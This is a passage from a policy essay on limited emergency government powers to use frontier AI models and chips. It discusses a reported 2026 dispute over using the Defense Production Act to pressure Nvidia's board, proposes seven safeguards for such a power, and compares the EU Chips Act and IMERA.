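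Incentives are a gentler way to get companies to take part. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible incentives for joining a national AI project, including payment, help with security, extra computing power and less bureaucracy. An emergency arrangement could use the same ones.

A narrow power addresses much of the second fear without adding much to the first. It lets the government call on the service, while the developer keeps the weights, runs the model and logs its use. A leader who wanted to misuse the power would need people in both the government and the developer to go along.

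### The Nvidia report

In November 2026, press reports raised the possibility that officials had considered using the Act for something far from its purpose. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, on 12 November after a personal scandal that raised security concerns. The board reinstated him on 23 November, hours after Trump publicly called for it (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

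The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and Emil Michael had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board. A Pentagon official replied that the discussions "never happened" and that none of the three men had proposed this, according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026).

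The Act gives a president no power over who runs a private company. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* reports that an administration official told the Post the Act could be used to force Nvidia to move production to less profitable military projects. If the account is right, officials discussed threatening such an order, which the Act arguably allows, to get Huang reinstated, which they had no power to order.

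The evidence does not establish that this happened or that any such threat reached the board. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors himself, and Vice President Vance reportedly helped assure them that the administration did not see Huang as a security threat. Senators from both parties have asked which officials advised the board and what they said.

The report is still a useful test for a new law. A court could strike down an order that had no plausible defence purpose, but an order for military chips would have one on paper. If the board gave in after a telephone call, the court would have no order to review. A law on emergency access should therefore prohibit officials from using the threat of an order to get something the law does not let them demand. It should also give companies an independent official to report such threats to.

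### What a limited power would contain

Seven safeguards would provide most of the limits that emergency powers need. The Defense Production Act already has weaker versions of some of them. The table applies them to the hypothetical attack on hospitals, and the time periods are suggestions.

| Safeguard | Rule for the hospital example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | A named official finds in writing that the attack threatens patients and that the government cannot buy the service in time | The official may exaggerate |
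| Fixed scope | 20,000 chips and one existing model, only to find and repair flaws | A new task needs a new order |
| Automatic end | The order expires after 30 days, and only Congress can extend it | Congress may be slow |
| Fair payment | The government pays normal rent, compensates displaced customers and accepts liability for stolen weights | Customers may inflate their losses |
| Grounds for refusal | The company can show that the task is impossible, unsafe or would cut off a critical service | Somebody has to judge this within a day |
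| Records | The developer and an inspector outside the department each keep a log of use | The logs would help an attacker |
| Review | A judge hears objections within 72 hours, and Congress gets a report within 30 days | Some evidence will be secret |

The scope rule would have excluded both retraining Claude and choosing Nvidia's chief executive. It would do little to hinder the response to a real emergency, when there is no time for either.

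The grounds for refusal need the most care. The power would be nearly voluntary if a developer could refuse by calling a use unsafe, but if it could not raise safety at all, officials might use a model that its developer knew would fail. CAISI's technical staff could give a quick opinion on the safety objection, and work could start on the parts that nobody disputes.

End dates work better on individual orders than on the whole law. The Defense Production Act's lapse in late 2025 affected good and bad uses alike. Contractors had to work out what it meant for priority-rated work, which Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* considered probably its most widespread effect on them.

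The best incentive for companies would be an eighth rule requiring officials to use an existing agreement on its own terms before they issue an order. This would produce the situation in the second row of the invented example. The rule would have to bind every department and cover export controls and supply chain labels. Otherwise, officials could apply the same pressure through another statute.

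### Two European laws

The European Union has two recent laws on priority supply in a crisis. The Chips Act (2023) covers semiconductors. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, or IMERA (2024), covers many other goods and has applied since May 2026. Under both, the European Commission proposes the emergency phase, but only the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can activate it. This is close to what Jackson wanted, since the Commission issues the orders but cannot declare the crisis by itself.

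| | Chips Act | IMERA |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency period | Up to 12 months | Up to 6 months |
| What the Commission can prioritise | Chips and the materials for making them | Crisis-relevant goods, excluding chips, medicines and energy |
| Who may receive a demand | Plants with a special EU status, and companies that accepted the condition in return for public support | Businesses in the EU generally |
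| Can the company refuse? | Only on limited grounds, such as lack of capacity or unreasonable hardship | Yes, but a request binds a company that accepts it |

The Chips Act comes closer to the American rated order, because a company must put the Commission's order ahead of its other contracts, at a fair and reasonable price. The main difference is that most of the companies the Act can compel have already received a subsidy or special status in return. A plant's owners can turn down the subsidy or status if they decide it isn't worth the obligation.

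IMERA reaches many more companies but leaves the first decision to them. It suits a crisis in which most suppliers want to help and mainly need legal protection for putting one customer ahead of another, but it would not help against a firm that refused.

Neither the Chips Act nor IMERA would secure access to frontier AI in an emergency. The Chips Act deals with making and delivering new chips, which would come too late for a short crisis. IMERA's priority requests concern goods, so they do not appear to cover time on a cloud company's installed chips or access to a model.

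The Chips Act's bargain would transfer well to American data centres. The Army's land leases and federal loans for secure buildings could require companies to let the government use a fixed share of the chips in an emergency, at an agreed price and for a limited time. Companies that disliked the condition could build elsewhere.
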